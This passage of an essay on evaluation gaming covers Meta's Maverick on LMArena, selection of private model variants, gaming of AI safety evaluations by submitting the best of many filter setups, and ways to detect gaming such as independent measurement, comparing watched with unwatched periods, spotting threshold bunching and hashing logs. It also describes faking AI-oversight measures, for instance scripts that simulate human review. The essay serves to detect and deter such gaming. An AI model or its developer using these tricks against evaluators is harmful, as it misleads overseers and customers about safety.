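The version of Maverick on LMArena's ranking was not the one Meta had released. Meta said in small print that the ranked version was experimental and optimized for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed the difference, because the ranked version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and theirs did not. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for anyone to inspect and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

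Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was tuned for chat and also did well on the ranking. It denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from companies. LMArena promised to update the rules to make results fair and reproducible.

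This was a milder offence than Volkswagen's, because Meta had disclosed the substitution, where a careful reader could find it. But a customer who chose Maverick for its rank would have got a different model from the one that was ranked.

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) described a less visible practice, in which a few companies could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. The study identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

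Trying many variants raises the best score even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose chance in the voting shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 27 equally good variants, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. If the company publishes only that score, readers will think the model is better than it is.

LMArena objected to the study, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit models, and that it was not unfair if some submitted more than others. It also said that it lists only models open to the public and keeps collecting votes on them after release. Fresh votes remove the lucky 20 points, but not the effect of choosing, from variants that really differ, the one that best suits the ranking's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also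 found that training on even limited extra data from the ranking could raise performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions marked by an AI system, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

Strictly applying a rule that listed models must be publicly available would have kept the experimental Maverick off the ranking. The study recommended that LMArena also limit the number of private variants and ban companies from withdrawing scores. LMArena saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public could not try. It could still publish how many variants each company had tested, so that readers could judge how much selection lay behind a score.

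The same trick would do more harm in a safety evaluation. A developer could try 27 combinations of model and filter on an evaluator's test, submit the one that scores best, and then release a version with looser filters because customers complained about refusals. Evaluators can guard against this by repeating some of their questions on the public product after release.

### Methods of detection

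Four methods of detecting gaming recur in these cases and in the earlier evidence from factories, clinics and air monitors. All four could work for AI, but they need different kinds of access.

| Method | Possible use on an AI organization | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the same thing independently | Estimate from computing records how much AI agents did, and compare this with the activity in the monitor's logs | Computing records from a team that doesn't run the monitor |
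| Compare watched and unwatched periods | Compare the time reviewers spent on each case during an audit with the time they spent in other weeks | Review logs for the whole year |
| Look for results bunched at a threshold | Plot review times against the required minimum, or test scores against the limit in a safety framework | Every individual result, since averages hide bunching |
| Use records that predate the check | Read alerts and staff messages from before anyone knew an audit was coming | Copies that the organization could not have edited later |

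An independent measurement helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. The EPA's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but the company still fooled it. The West Virginia researchers found the excess emissions because they measured the exhaust under different conditions. For the same reason, a second AI evaluator adds little by running the same public test through the same kind of account.

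Comparing watched with unwatched periods takes a lot of data when the difference is small. If review times have a standard deviation of s, and the auditor wants a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of d, the number of cases needed from each period is roughly

n = 16 × (s / d)²

Suppose reviewers average 40 seconds a case, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the auditor wants to detect a slowdown of 4 seconds during visits. The standard deviation is 15 times the slowdown, so the auditor needs about 3,600 cases from each period. An insurer the size of Cigna would have more than enough. But cases from one week share the same staff and workload, so an unusual week could look like gaming. The auditor should compare several visits before drawing a conclusion.

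Outsiders can make a similar comparison without logs by sending matched requests from a known evaluator's account and from an account that looks like an ordinary customer's.

Once someone has identified the periods when nobody is checking, inspectors can time their visits to match. National payroll records showed that nursing home staffing was much lower at weekends, with only 17 minutes of registered nurses' time per resident per day. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department, Medicare now tells state inspectors which homes report low weekend staffing, so that they can choose which homes to visit at weekends.

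Bunching is easy to look for but also easy to misread. People who work just hard enough to meet a standard will also produce results just inside it, and in Gujarat backchecks were needed to establish that the auditors had made up their results. Seeing a pattern also takes many results. Five or six developers with a few models each will never produce enough scores, but a deployer that requires at least a minute's review of each case might have 100,000 review times. If a third of them fell between 60 and 62 seconds, reviewers would probably be leaving files open until the minute was up.

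Records that predate a check are the most useful if nobody has altered them. A developer could make changes to its logs detectable without revealing their contents. Each night its software would calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the day's logs. The developer would send the hash to an outside body. An auditor who later read the logs would recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the developer had sent. If KPMG had deposited a hash of its papers on the day it issued each audit report, the revised papers would not have matched.

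A hash can't show whether a log was accurate or complete to begin with. Gaps in a log deserve as much attention as its contents. Some American air monitors, for example, tended to stop recording when the authorities expected dirty air.

People inside KPMG ended the firm's scheme. Technical methods should therefore be accompanied by protection for employees who report gaming, particularly when only a few colleagues can see the scheme.

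### Will organizations game every measure?

Sceptics often cite Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Evidence from nursing homes gives the law some support. When Medicare began to publish star ratings, the staffing increase during inspections at Oklahoma nursing homes grew from 5.0% to 7.9%, with the growth concentrated in homes with worse patient outcomes. Huang and Hirth cite a 2012 study by Susan Lu, who found that nursing homes improved the kinds of care that appeared in public reports while other kinds got worse.

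But staffing also rose after the ratings began on ordinary days, when no inspector was there. Huang and Hirth can't be sure that the ratings caused this rise. If they did, the ratings led to both more gaming and better care.

A later rule also had mixed results. In 2018 Medicare announced it would cut a nursing home's staffing rating to one star if the home reported seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse. The number of homes reporting any such days fell by 27%, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The number reporting days with some registered-nurse time, but less than the eight hours the law requires, rose by 7%. Some homes had evidently done the least that would avoid the penalty, though their residents still saw a nurse on days when they otherwise might not have.

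Whether a measure survives depends largely on what it costs to fake. An organization that cares only about money will game a check if

cost of faking + (chance of detection × penalty) < cost of complying

Volkswagen's software was cheap, and complying would have meant an engine that customers didn't want. The company's penalties and settlements in the United States eventually came to about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars. That would have deterred almost anyone who expected to pay it, but Volkswagen had sold the cars for years without being caught.

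Making faking more expensive is more dependable than relying on fear of a remote penalty. The nursing homes could raise their staffing for an inspection only by paying for real staff, who looked after residents, and they could afford this for three days a year. If a home couldn't tell which days counted, faking good staffing would cost as much as having it, because the home would have to pay for the extra staff all year.

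Some measures of AI oversight are easy to fake. For example, a script can hold a file open for a minute to make it look as if someone reviewed it. Computing records are much harder to forge when they must agree with electricity bills and a cloud provider's invoices, because other companies hold the originals.

Planted errors are even harder to game. A reviewer who can't tell them from real cases has to read every file carefully to find them, which is the reviewer's job. A deployer could cheat by having a second AI system search for errors and pass them to the reviewers. Its claim of careful human review would be false, but the second system couldn't tell which errors were planted either, so it would also catch real ones.
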